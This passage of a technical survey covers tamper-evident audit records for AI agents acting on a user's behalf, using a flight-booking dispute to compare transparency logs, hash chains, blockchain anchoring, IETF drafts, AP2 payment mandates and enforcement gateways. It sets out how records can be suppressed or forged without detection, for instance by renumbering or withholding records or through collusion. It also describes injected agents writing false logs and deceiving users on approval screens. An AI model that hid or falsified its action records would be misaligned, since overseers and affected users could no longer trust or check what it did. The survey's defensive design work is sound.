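4. Confirm that the sequence number is one higher than that of the previous record.

Only the first step and the signature check require the record itself. The agency could therefore give an auditor a thousand headers to show that the links are intact, but disclose only the record about this traveller. The headers still reveal when and how often the agent acted, so Emirdag recommends restricting access to them as strictly as to the records.

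The custodian has to reject a record if its previous hash or sequence number is wrong. It also has to check that the action took place no later than the time the deployer's software captured it, and that the capture took place within 300 seconds of submission. The agency therefore can't wait six weeks for a complaint and then submit a record supposedly captured on the day of the booking. The April rules don't limit the time between an action and its capture, so the agency could submit a new record today with an action time in May. But the receipt includes the time of admission, so an auditor would see that the record arrived late.

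Because each record contains the hash of the one before, an agent that does several things at once has to put its records in a queue. This might slow down a busy agent, but it should prevent the silent losses that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured when several processes wrote to one log.

Emirdag uses a chain instead of a Merkle tree and describes the guarantee as the same, but a chain takes more work to check. If the agent has acted 10,000 times since an auditor's last receipt, the auditor needs 10,000 headers to rule out a rewrite, compared with about 15 hashes for a tree.

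#### How independent the custodian is

Emirdag requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves, and states that the guarantees are void if one company is both deployer and custodian. If the deployer and the custodian collude, they can invent, change or suppress records. Emirdag describes this as the fundamental limit of any evidence system with two parties.

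The April version doesn't add a third-party witness. It claims that the SCITT architecture guarantees that everyone sees the same version of the chain, but this guarantee depends heavily on the custodian being honest, which it lists as an assumption. Two receipts for record 7 with different chain hashes would expose a dishonest custodian, but only if their holders compare them. A cautious deployer could also register the same record with a second log, which Birkholz and colleagues allow.

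The draft doesn't specify who pays the custodian. If the deployer pays, as companies pay their own auditors, the custodian has some reason to please the deployer. Emirdag works for VERIDIC, which publishes the specification for this record format, and the company presumably benefits if the format spreads.

A custodian also learns far more than a witness does. It has to read the record to check that the required fields have values and that the action type is valid, so it sees the traveller's identifier and price limit unless the deployer has removed them. But the custodian can produce the missing record after the agency has deleted its own copy, which a witness can't do because it has only a number and a hash.

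### What sequence numbers can and can't prove

Emirdag argues that a gap in the sequence numbers gives evidence of suppression, even if an attacker controls the software that captures the actions. Whether there is a gap depends on when the suppression happens. Imagine that the agency wants to hide the purchase that would have been record 7:

| What the agency does | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|
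| Registers record 7, then deletes its own copy | A gap between 6 and 8, and the custodian's copy of 7 |
| Signs record 7, withholds it and submits record 8 | The custodian rejects record 8 because it doesn't follow record 6 |
| Withholds record 7, then gives the next action the number 7 and signs it | No gap |
| Never creates a record of the purchase | No gap |
| Makes the purchase with a second agent that it never registered | No gap, because each agent has a separate chain |
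| Stops submitting records after record 6 | No gap, because an idle agent's chain looks the same |

In the first two cases, the agency had already given the purchase a number that it couldn't take back. In the others, it gave the number to the next action or didn't assign it. The draft also lets the custodian assign the numbers at admission. This changes little because the custodian can't number something it never receives.

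The same limit applies to the witness in halo-record. It can't reveal a hand-off that nobody wrote down, although Kuan's page calls its result a "completeness verdict". The witness proves that the agency hasn't deleted anything that was in the log when the witness last checked it. IETF's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a rival profile, is more careful and explicitly does not claim that the recorded inputs are true or complete.

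Regular records of inactivity would help with the last row of the table. An agent could register a short "no actions" record for each idle hour, much as AWS does with its digests. If an agency stopped logging altogether, there would then be a noticeable gap in the records. But the agency could still leave out one purchase and register everything else.

An auditor can catch that only with the records of another participant. If the airline has registered the sale with a hash of the agency's request, and the agency's chain has no matching record, the auditor can see the omission. Sharif's format supports a similar check inside one company. An agent that splits its work into parallel branches must open a new session for each branch and refer to it in the hand-off record, so a deleted branch leaves a reference to a session that no longer exists. The company could also remove the reference without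 being detected, unless an outsider already had the parent session's hash.

### Status of the proposals

The general architecture is finished, while the agent formats built on it or alongside it are not.

| Document | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues | RFC 9943, June 2026 | Proposed Standard |
| SCITT's interface for submitting records | Version 11, 26 June 2026 | With the editors who prepare standards for publication |
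| Agent profile, by Emirdag | Version 01, 12 October 2026 | Individual draft |
| Agent Audit Trail, by Sharif | Version 01, 19 August 2026 | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |

The IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, shows one intellectual-property disclosure for Emirdag's profile, which normally means a patent or patent application may cover part of it. A company that wants to adopt the profile should read that disclosure first.

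There are also many competing formats. In late November 2026 the list had 39 related documents, 15 of them with "agent" in their titles. One of those 15 was only a notice that its author had discontinued the draft. Anyone can submit a draft, so the count reflects interest rather than use. A log operator would probably have to support several of these formats or choose one and risk that it isn't widely adopted.

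Kuan's package is already available, but he told Help Net Security that most of its users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Anchoring a hash in a public blockchain

A deployer that doesn't want to rely on a custodian can publish its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many unrelated computers copy and extend. Sharif suggests this for the hash in a session's closing record. In the flight case, the agency's session would contain a record of its hand-off to the airline. When the session ends, the agency computes the 32-byte session hash and pays to include it in a blockchain transaction. Years later, an auditor can recompute the hash from the agency's file and compare it with the published one.

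The agency can't change or withdraw the published hash, and there is no single custodian it could bribe. The ledger also shows roughly when the agency published the hash, so the session's records must have been written by then. Haber and Stornetta's newspaper notices did much the same in the 1990s, but a blockchain is easier to search and accepts new entries at any time.

A published hash doesn't prove that there was only one version of the session. On the day of the booking, the agency could write two versions of the hand-off, one for "any class" and one for "economy", publish both hashes, and after the complaint produce whichever file suits it. The other hash would still be on the ledger, but nobody could tell from the hash alone which session it belongs to. To rule this out, the agency would have to publish each hash under a fixed agent ID and sequence number, and someone would have to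 check the series. A log's admission rules and witnesses already provide these safeguards.

Anchoring also starts late, because Sharif's session hash doesn't exist until the session closes. Until then, the agency can reseal everything, and a session that crashes may never get a hash.

Publishing a hash on a blockchain requires a transaction fee and a wait. Bitcoin, for example, adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes. A deployer with many sessions can arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only the root, so a thousand sessions cost as much as one, but it then has to store an inclusion proof for each session and wait until the batch is full. The publication is permanent and public, so competitors could learn how busy the agency is if they can link the transactions to it.

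A time-stamping authority, a company that signs a hash together with the current time, is faster. Sharif estimates 50 to 200 milliseconds per request and recommends batching these too. The auditor has to trust the authority, but only a little, because the authority sees only a hash and probably doesn't know whose flight is in dispute. A blockchain therefore seems worthwhile mainly where the parties can't agree on an outside company to trust.

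### The case for ordinary write-once storage

Many deployers may not need an independent party to keep their logs. A bank whose agents hand work only to the bank's other agents mostly wants to know what went wrong and who is responsible. The people most likely to tamper with its log are an intruder and an employee who wants to hide a mistake. The bank can stop both by sending each record to storage that accepts new files but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones, and by giving control of the storage account to a team that doesn't run the agents.

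Unlike a hash chain, this arrangement has the advantage of preventing the deletion. With a chain and a witness, the bank would find out that Tuesday's records are missing, but with write-once storage it would still have them. The bank's staff also already know the tools, whereas a transparency log needs signing keys, receipts and somebody who regularly checks the proofs.

People who propose hash chains also rely partly on such storage. For deployments that need strong integrity, Sharif recommends keeping a searchable copy of the log with the agent's operator and an append-only copy with a different party, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. Software should compare the two copies every hour or every day. Emirdag requires write-once storage in addition to the hash chain, arguing that neither the chain nor the custodian's policy is enough on its own.

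The argument weakens when the whole company is under suspicion, because a chief executive can give orders to both the engineers and the compliance team. Some cloud providers offer a lock that even the account's owner can't remove before a set date, which in effect makes the provider an independent custodian. But the company still decides what to store. It could also fill a second account with an invented history and show that one to the court, and an outsider who didn't know about the first account would have no reason to ask for it.

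For hand-offs within one organisation, locked storage under separate control is usually enough, and a hash chain takes little work to add and lets people check the copies they receive. The booking agency's case is different because the traveller and the airline have no reason to trust its compliance team. The agency could keep the same storage and send its latest record count and hash to the airline with every request. This would give both sides most of the benefit of a witness before either pays for a transparency log.

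## A proposed standard for linking records across services

If the booking agency leaves a purchase out of its log, an auditor may still find the sale in the airline's log. But the airline probably files sales under its own booking numbers, so the auditor has to work out which sale came from this traveller's request. Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose draft supplied the flight example, propose that every company keep its own records and mark them with shared identifiers.

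The draft's architecture is for investigations after the event. Software might also be able to use the records to stop a bad purchase in progress, but the draft leaves that out of scope.

### Why each participant writes its own records

Under the draft, the user's software records requests and approvals, agents record their decisions and hand-offs, and services record what happened when an agent called them. Services are supposed to record the agent's request as it arrived, not as the agent describes it. No central observer watches the whole job, so an auditor doesn't have to trust any single party's account.

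This protection is weaker at the start of the chain. One company often makes both the app the user types into and the agent that acts on the request, so it would write both sets of records. If its agent dropped the price limit, the company could delete the limit from the record of the user's request, and the two records would agree.

### The audit context

The shared identifiers form what Kühlewind and Birkholz call the audit context. It travels with each call from one program to the next, and every program copies it into its own records. One option is to send it in HTTP headers, the labelled lines that accompany a web request. When the agency calls the airline, the headers might hold these values:

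| Proposed header | What it holds | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Trace-ID | Identifier of the whole job | trip-77 |
| Audit-Parent-ID | The event just before this call | del-2 |
| Audit-Actor | Who is calling | agency-agent |
| Audit-On-Behalf-Of | For whom | traveller-482 |
| Audit-Delegation-Chain | Everyone involved so far | traveller-482, user-agent, agency-agent |
| Audit-Auth-State | Reference to the current authority | auth-2 |

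The context can also go inside an access token, where the authorization server's signature protects it. A plain header has no such protection, so the agency could remove the user's agent from the list before it calls the airline. If anyone kept the token, an auditor might notice the change by comparing the header with the token's signed list of actors. The draft doesn't yet include its planned rules for reconciling the two lists.

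The context is useful only if every company passes it on. Programs inside one system already attach trace identifiers to their calls, but Brian Trammell said at an IETF session on agent communication in July 2026 that this works only in closed environments, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). One team at the airline can require all of the airline's programs to keep the identifier, but nobody can require the airline, the agency and the user's app all to keep it. Some companies may also refuse because shared identifiers reveal who works with whom.

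### Four types of record

The draft defines four types of record:

- **Interaction records** hold what passes between a user and an agent, including prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. They can also hold a conversation between two agents.
- **Action records** describe something an agent did to an outside system, such as buying a seat.
- **Delegation records** are the records of hand-offs described in the introduction.
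- **Authorisation transition records** show a change in what someone may do. Each gives the permissions before and after, the event that caused the change and the party responsible.

The last type is the main addition to the other designs. A delegation record shows the authority an agent received at 10:01, but the user may have widened or withdrawn it by 10:05. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a procurement agent that orders stock for weeks while approvals and company policies change. An auditor who saw only the first grant would misjudge most of the agent's later orders.

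The draft is unclear about who writes action records. Its overview assigns them to the agent and gives services a "service record", which is not among the four record types. Later sections place the action record at the boundary where the action took effect, which suggests that the airline would write it. The later version is better for an auditor because the agency would not write the only record of its own purchase.

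The leading candidate format for conversations between users and agents is Verifiable Agent Conversation Records, a separate draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele last revised on 31 August 2026. The finished interaction record should also be able to hold tool calls and any reasoning the model exposes. Since conversations are often private, a company could register only a conversation's hash with an outside log and keep the text to itself.

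### Working out what authority was in force

Suppose that the traveller complains and the companies produce the following records, all marked trip-77:

| Time | Record | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | int-1, interaction | The user's app | "Book me a cheap flight, economy, under €150." |
| 10:00 | auth-1, authorisation transition | The user's agent | From no authority to one economy seat under €150, until 10:30 |
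| 10:01 | del-1, delegation | The user's agent | To the agency: one economy seat under €150, until 10:30 |
| 10:03 | auth-2, authorisation transition | The agency | From economy under €150 to any class under €700, approved by the user in int-2 |
| 10:04 | del-2, delegation | The agency | To the airline: one seat, any class, under €700 |
| 10:05 | act-1, action | The airline | Sold one business-class seat for €640 |

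To find out whether the agency was allowed to buy the ticket, the auditor does the following:

1. Take the authorisation transitions up to 10:05 and apply them in order. The first allows an economy seat under €150, and the second replaces this with any class under €700. According to these records, the agency had enough authority to spend €640.
2. Follow each transition's parent_id back to the event that caused it. The first leads to int-1, the user's original request. The second should lead to int-2, the user's approval.
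3. Look for int-2. The user's app has no such record.

Without the second transition, the limit was still €150 and the agency overspent by €490. The agency may have invented the approval, or the company behind the app may have lost or deleted it. The auditor can't settle this from the records alone, but now knows that the refund depends on one click at 10:03.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want users to express their intent in a form that others can verify, such as a signed grant. If the agency could produce an approval signed with the traveller's own key, the auditor could accept it even though the app has no copy. If the approval were instead a supposed click on "accept" on the agency's website, the agency would have written int-2 itself, so the record would be weak evidence.

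The agency and the airline could also disagree about the hand-off between them. The agency's del-2 might read "any class" while the airline's record of the incoming request reads "business class only". The auditor would then know that one record was wrong, but would need something like the agency's signature on the original request to tell which.

The order of events is less certain than it appears in the table, because each company uses its own clock. If the user's cancellation was recorded at 10:04:58 and the airline's sale of the seat at 10:05:00, a three-second difference between their clocks could mean that the sale came first. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, an email thread on the IETF's lists, Sato (2026) suggests epoch markers, a shared reference that lets separate systems place records in time without synchronised clocks. They would help here only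 if a new marker appeared every second or so.

The draft's sample records share one trace identifier. If an auditor read them as a single job, this kind of check would reveal two problems. The agent adds an event to a calendar at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve writing to the calendar until 10:02. At 10:01, the agent gives another agent permission to send email, though no record shows that the first agent had that permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably wrote the samples as separate illustrations, but in a real log either discrepancy would need an explanation.

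### Attestation and transparency

Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two optional ways to strengthen a record. Attestation is evidence of what software produced the record and in what configuration. Transparency uses a log's receipt as evidence that the record existed at the time claimed.

The strongest form of attestation follows an IETF architecture called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). For the airline's recording software, it would work roughly like this:

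1. The airline's machine measures the software it is running, typically by hashing the program and its settings, and signs the measurements with a protected key.
2. A verifier, ideally outside the airline, compares them with reference values for the approved version.
3. The verifier signs the result.
4. The recorder puts the result in the record of the sale, or a reference to it.

The auditor can then rule out that the airline replaced its recorder with a version that changes "economy" to "business class". But the airline could have run the approved recorder six weeks after the booking and fed it an invented sale. A receipt from the day of the booking would rule that out. A receipt alone isn't enough, because a doctored recorder can register a false record within seconds of the sale. A record with both a receipt and evidence that the approved recorder produced it is much harder to fake, although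 the approved recorder will still store false information if another program sends it.

In the draft, "attestation" also covers much weaker evidence. A company that signs its own record has attested it, even though nobody has examined its software, so an auditor needs to know which kind of attestation a record contains. The draft also treats missing evidence about the software as worth recording. If the airline attested every sale except this one, for example, the auditor would want to know why.

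Either safeguard can fail if the party providing it is dishonest. For high-risk uses, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend checking the evidence against independent reference values and registering each record with several logs, then comparing the results.

### Keeping the recorder outside the agent

The architecture assumes that the agent is untrustworthy, because the auditor is investigating its behaviour. An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page might write a false record of what it did, or none. An agent's record of itself is useful to engineers, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that it "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party", meaning that it can't give an outsider proof that the deployer can't plausibly deny. They therefore want a separate service to put records into a standard form, sign them with its own key and register them with a log.

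Other proposals separate the two more strictly. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs every statement, so an agent can't forge its own record. Sato proposes a "governance kernel", software that controls the agent and creates and signs the records inside an attested environment. Sato, who was promoting his own draft, claims that neither the agent nor its operator could then suppress a record. The claim about the operator seems too strong, because an operator could presumably run a second agent without the kernel.

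Kühlewind and Birkholz let the program that hosts an agent act as its recorder, which is simpler to deploy. They accept that the host and the agent could then collude, and propose registering records with a transparency log as a remedy. Registration only partly replaces an independent recorder, because the host can still leave records out. If registration has to wait for a network connection, the host can also change the record in the meantime.

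#### When each agent has its own store

Another option removes the outside store. Each agent keeps its own, and sends its records to the store of whichever agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already have. For the flight, the stores would hold copies as follows:

| Record | User's agent | Agency | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off from the user's agent to the agency | Yes | Yes | No |
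| Hand-off from the agency to the airline | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agency's hand-off to its own subagent | No | Yes, in two stores | No |

This requires few extra resources and gives the airline a copy that the agency can't change. But the company under suspicion also operates a store, so Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this option requires more trust in that company. The agency and the airline could together delete every copy of the hand-off between them, whereas an independent store would still have one. Hand-offs inside the agency lose the most protection, because a second copy held by the same company guards against a crash but doesn't stop the company from tampering with both copies.

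The draft lets deployers combine the two approaches. For example, the agency could exchange records of ordinary fare searches with the airline, and send records of purchases to an independent store as well.

### What the architecture leaves unsolved

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three cases that their architecture doesn't solve. The first is a service that refuses to record what happened when an agent called it. If the airline kept no record of the agency's request, the auditor would have to rely on the agency's account, and the architecture can't make the airline keep one. The agency could choose to deal only with airlines that keep such records, but it may not want to if it expects to be at fault.

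The operators in every role could also collude to write a consistent false history from the user's request to the sale, and this problem is unsolved. Collusion may take fewer companies than there are roles, because one large technology company could supply the user's app, the agent, the recorder and the store, leaving the airline as the only outside source.

The third case is model alignment, or whether the model pursues what its user wants. Complete and accurate records could show that the agent ignored three economy seats and chose business class, but they wouldn't make it choose differently. They might not explain the choice either, particularly if the model's reasoning isn't available.

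### The declined working group

The architecture has no official standing. On 13 November 2026, the IETF still listed it as an individual draft with no stream, or route to publication. The current version dates from 7 September and expires on 11 March 2027. Even when finished, it would only be informational, because it leaves the record formats, the headers and the rules for attestation and logging to future work. Two companies that implemented the draft today therefore probably couldn't read each other's records.

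In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group that would write these specifications. The other proponents were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. Such a session tests whether a topic has enough consensus, energy and focus for a new group, as Wood explains in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July, less than two weeks before the Vienna meeting. The public history of the request includes no reason. Kühlewind had filed the request on 22 May, which was the deadline for the meeting and only four days after the date on the first version of the architecture.

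Overlap with existing groups may have counted against the proposal. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Brooks, 2026) quotes Thomas Fossati, who saw "quite a lot of overlap" with four groups, including those for OAuth and SCITT. He thought this was both good and bad, and advised telling those groups about the plan, which Kühlewind and Birkholz did. The IETF wasn't rejecting work on agents in general. It had already approved a session on how agents find each other, according to its *BOF Requests*.

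Other replies on the lists questioned the scope. Brooks asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind answered that the group would rely on other groups' work for this, and added a sentence to the proposed charter to make that clear. Sweeney, who had pointed out that many shops identify an agent only by a session cookie, asked for guidance on chains in which some hops don't use OAuth. Kühlewind replied that the architecture should work with other kinds of authorisation, but that specifying how to compose such chains was out of scope. The limited scope keeps the project manageable, but an auditor of consumer purchases would still have to piece together the hops that Sweeney described.

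Participants in the July session on agent communication raised problems that apply equally to AUDIT. In a show of hands, 154 people favoured forming a group and 51 opposed it, but only 38 thought the proposed scope was right, while 124 did not. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorisation information agents would pass around is very complicated, and that nobody had demonstrated a safe way to handle it. This account comes from draft minutes that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' records, and the speakers' names are provisional.

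At the same session, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent, even after its session has ended and its credentials have expired. The architecture is vulnerable to this objection because an agent that signs its own records uses a key tied to a normally short-lived credential. A year after the flight, an auditor might be able to verify the signature of "agency-agent" but not find out which company ran it. The agency could reduce this problem now by putting its legal name in every record and keeping a list of the keys its agents have used.

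## Signed mandates checked before an agent acts

In the records of trip-77, the refund depended on an approval at 10:03 that only the agency had written down. A mandate makes such a dispute less likely because the principal signs it before the agent acts, and it specifies what the agent may do. To show that a business-class seat was authorized, the agency would need a signed mandate that covers it. Software can also check the mandate before any payment and block a purchase that violates it.

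Payments suit this approach because a purchase already passes through several companies, any of which can refuse it. The main example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2.

### Two mandates, open or closed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines five roles. In the flight case, the user's agent is the shopping agent and the booking agency is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the user's card details, and a payment processor charges the card for the agency. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen where the user reads and approves the terms. No language model may run it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker, including the user's own.

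There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the money, and the credential provider, card network and payment processor check it. Either kind is closed if it describes one exact purchase, or open if it only sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
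| Open checkout | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Acceptable items and merchants |
| Open payment | The same | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method and date |
| Closed checkout | The same if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The merchant's exact offer |
| Closed payment | The same if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The exact amount, payee and card |

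A purchase needs only the closed mandates if the user is present to approve it. Otherwise, the user approves the open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its private key. The open mandates contain the matching public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

Hashes link the documents. In the outline below, C is the agency's signed offer, which lists the seat, the price and the terms. The hashes in parentheses appear only when the user is absent.

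```
open checkout mandate   = limits on items and merchants
open payment mandate    = limits on the money, H(open checkout mandate)

closed checkout mandate = C, H(C), (H(open checkout mandate))
closed payment mandate  = amount, payee, card, H(C), (H(open payment mandate))

checkout receipt        = result, H(closed checkout mandate)
payment receipt         = result, H(closed payment mandate)
```

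The agency signs the checkout receipt, and the payment processor signs the payment receipt. An investigator can trace either receipt back to the user's approval. If the agency swaps an economy offer for a business-class one after the user approves, H(C) changes and neither closed mandate matches the new offer. In UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2's mandates, the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the agency's signature on its offer.

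The split between the two mandates limits what each company learns. The payment companies see the amount and H(C), but they don't need to know where the traveller is going. AP2 calls for the agency to use a type of signature that includes random data, so that the payment companies can't find C by hashing guesses. The agency doesn't need the open payment mandate, so it doesn't have to learn that the traveller would have paid up to €150. An agency that processes its own payments would see that limit, but only after it had signed a price.

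### A disputed ticket with the user present

Suppose that the user's agent chose the €640 business-class seat, the trusted surface showed it, and the traveller approved it with a fingerprint. Two weeks later the traveller asks for a refund, because the original request was for something cheap. Under AP2's rules for disputes, an investigator does the following:

1. Verify the signature on the checkout mandate, and hash the agency's offer to confirm that the mandate refers to it. It does, and the offer is for business class at €640.
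2. Compare the hash in the checkout receipt with the checkout mandate. They match, so this is the mandate that the agency accepted.
3. Verify the payment mandate, and confirm that it contains the hash of the same offer. It does, and the amount is €640.
4. Compare the hash in the payment receipt with the payment mandate. They match too.

The evidence favours the agency. The traveller approved this seat at this price, and the word "cheap" isn't in either mandate because neither has a field for the traveller's original words.

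The traveller could reply that business class never appeared on the screen. AP2 treats the verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but a signature covers only data, not how the screen looked. In one sample request, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen and the mandate as separate items. The wallet would have to make sure that the two match. Otherwise an agent under an attacker's control could show "economy" and have the traveller sign for business class.

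The traveller could also deny having approved anything, and the strength of that denial depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows a wallet to sign with a key tied to a credential that a trusted issuer gave the user. It also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after its app has asked the user. The second option is simpler because the user needs no credential in advance, but, as with HDP's issuer, the company that signs may be the one at fault.

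### A disputed ticket with the user absent

Now suppose the traveller wants the agent to buy a seat when the price drops, and approves two open mandates before leaving. The mandates allow the agent to buy one listed ticket from this agency for at most €150.

If the agent picks the €640 seat, the credential provider compares the open payment mandate with the closed one, finds that the amount is over the limit, and refuses to release the means of payment, so no ticket is bought. If the sale went through anyway, comparing the two mandates would show that the provider had failed to make a compulsory check.

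A cheaper mistake is harder to catch. If the traveller asked for a refundable ticket and the agent bought a non-refundable economy seat for €140, every check would pass, because AP2 has no limit type for refunds or cabin class. It defines two types of limit for the checkout and eight for the payment, which cover merchants, items, amounts, dates, repeat purchases and payment methods. The agency's signed offer may well show that the ticket was sold as non-refundable, but it doesn't prove that the traveller asked for a refundable one.

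The list of items is a partial workaround. Each acceptable item has an identifier, and the basket must match the list exactly, so the agency can't add travel insurance. If the agency gives refundable tickets their own identifiers, the list could contain only those. But the agent writes the list, so if it includes a non-refundable ticket by mistake, the traveller has to spot the wrong entry on the approval screen.

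Developers can also define new types of limit, such as "refundable only". A merchant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as not met, and can then ask the user to come back and approve the exact purchase. This is safe, but a traveller with unusual requirements would probably get many such requests until merchants adopted the new type.

An attacker might try to buy two €140 seats with one open mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected, and relies on ordinary code around the language model to enforce this. Credential providers and networks are allowed but not required to refuse a duplicate. If the agent's code fails and they don't check for duplicates, both purchases can go through because each is within the mandate's limits.

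These mandates also cover only the sale between the traveller and the agency. AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. If the traveller's agent passed the shopping to a second agent, the traveller would need another kind of record to show this, such as a token with an entry for each delegation.

### Who bears the loss

AP2 aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own principles on liability, but its specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. Who pays for a wrong ticket therefore still depends on the card network's rules, even when the traveller has perfect evidence. According to the documentation, the network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the complaint to help it decide.

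When a purchase breaks a limit, the evidence shows which company should have refused it, though AP2 doesn't make that company pay. When a purchase fits every limit, as the €140 ticket did, the evidence mostly helps the agency.

The network may also have trouble getting the evidence. It can hold the payment mandate, but only the shopping agent and the merchant are expected to have the checkout mandate, and both have an interest in the outcome. Without the checkout mandate, the network knows the amount and has a hash of the offer, but can't tell whether the seat was in business class. AP2 says an automatic way to request the checkout mandate would be very useful, and suggests that the offer's hash could be the key for the request. It doesn't yet define how to make that request, or specify how long anyone must keep the mandates.

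### Adoption and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. This support is only weak evidence that AP2 is in use. AP2's FAQ describes sample agents that shop with simulated payment providers, and it places fully delegated purchases "in the near future".

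The documentation is also inconsistent. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If a developer copied that format and wrote 150.00 for the traveller's limit, the credential provider might read it as €1.50.

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for login standards, announced that Google had donated AP2 to it, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Version 0.2, released alongside the donation, added purchases made while the user is absent. The alliance describes AP2 as part of an initial foundation for specifications it is still developing. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing them, so the card networks that would judge disputes are helping to write the format of the evidence.

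Mastercard contributed a second framework, Verifiable Intent, which the FIDO Alliance says was developed with Google and is compatible with AP2. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how to represent and verify that consent as evidence. The boundary isn't obvious, since AP2 already has signed mandates and steps for verifying them in a dispute. A single format would be easier for merchants than two compatible ones, and the alliance may eventually produce one.

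### Writing the record before the action

AP2 relies on merchants and payment companies that can refuse the agent's request. When an agent deletes a file on its deployer's server, no outside party can do this. The deployer can instead put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each request and stores a record before allowing the action.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway of this kind. If the booking agency used it, a purchase would go like this:

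1. The agency's agent asks to buy a seat.
2. The gateway checks six conditions. Among other things, the purchase must fit the authority passed down to this agent and the task that someone declared at the start, and the gateway must be able to reach the store that holds the records.
3. The gateway writes a record of the action, the agent, its scope, the version of the policy and the decision. The record also contains the hash of the one before.
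4. The gateway forwards the request to the airline.

If the store doesn't respond, the gateway refuses the purchase. Muruaga requires only that the store be reachable in one passage, but in another requires the gateway to commit the record before the action. The stricter rule matters because a store that responds at step 2 can still fail at step 3.

The order of the steps determines what a crash leaves behind:

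| When the gateway crashes | If it writes the record first | If it acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Before both steps | No record and no ticket | No record and no ticket |
| Between the two steps | A record but no ticket | A ticket but no record |
| After both steps | A record and a ticket | A record and a ticket |

Writing the record before the purchase is better for an auditor, who would question an extra record but might not notice a missing one. But that record can't show whether the airline accepted the purchase. If the first attempt failed and the second succeeded, an auditor might conclude from the log that the agency bought two seats. The gateway should therefore add a second record with the outcome, as AP2 does with its receipts.

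Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 cases, most of which test whether the gateway stops an attack. It tests the records mainly with 99 invented delegation chains, two to eight hops long. In some of these, the store was cut off at the start or partway through a session. The gateway gave the expected answer in all 99. In a separate set of attacks, an agent tried to act while the store was down, and the gateway refused. This is reasonable evidence that the gateway follows its own rules, though Muruaga designed both the gateway and these tests.

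On an idle laptop processor, 99% of the checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. This excludes the time to write to the evidence store, which a record-first design adds to every action.

### A gateway that enforces a signed mandate

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines a gateway with a mandate that the principal signs. The gateway sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway looks like the tool itself to the agent.

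Each mandate names the principal and the agent, gives a period of validity, and lists the actions it allows. For the traveller's agent, one entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Flight example |
|---|---|
| Tool | book_flight |
| Limits on the tool's inputs | Cabin is economy, refundable is yes, price is at most €150 |
| Human approval | Confirm |
| Quota | One booking |

The limits can apply to any of the tool's inputs. The mandate can therefore rule out the €140 ticket that AP2's standard limits allow, but only if the booking tool has a field for refunds.

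"Confirm" means that the gateway holds the request until a person approves it. The other settings either allow a matching request automatically or forbid it. The gateway refuses any request that no entry covers, and no language model takes part in the decision. If the mandate permits delegation, an agent can issue a narrower mandate to another agent, but it can't change "confirm" to automatic approval. Like a liability firebreak, "confirm" requires the agent to stop and ask for fresh authority.

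The gateway records every decision, including refusals, in a hash chain, along with the mandate that applied and the result of each check. An auditor could see that the agent tried to buy business class three times before it found an economy seat, and that the limits on price and cabin blocked those attempts. Muruaga promises a record only for actions that the gateway admits, so an auditor might never learn about such attempts. In Mandato, a hash can replace a sensitive input such as a passport number. If the traveller later approves a purchase that the gateway refused, the approval becomes a new signed entry and the refusal stays in the log.

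Mandato periodically computes a Merkle root over the latest records and has an outside authority timestamp it. Racioppi concedes that a deployer can suppress records before that happens, just as it can between a witness's visits. Shorter intervals or a second signer would help but would add some overhead.

Mandato has no test results yet because Racioppi is still building it. The most relevant planned test would restart the gateway and interrupt its decision service, then compare the requests that reached the tools with the records in the log. The target is a record for every such request, and Racioppi would count any gap as a defect. This is a good test of completeness because the tools provide a count from outside the log. Another planned test would measure how long an independent checker takes to check a log of a million records.

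### Complete for whatever passes through

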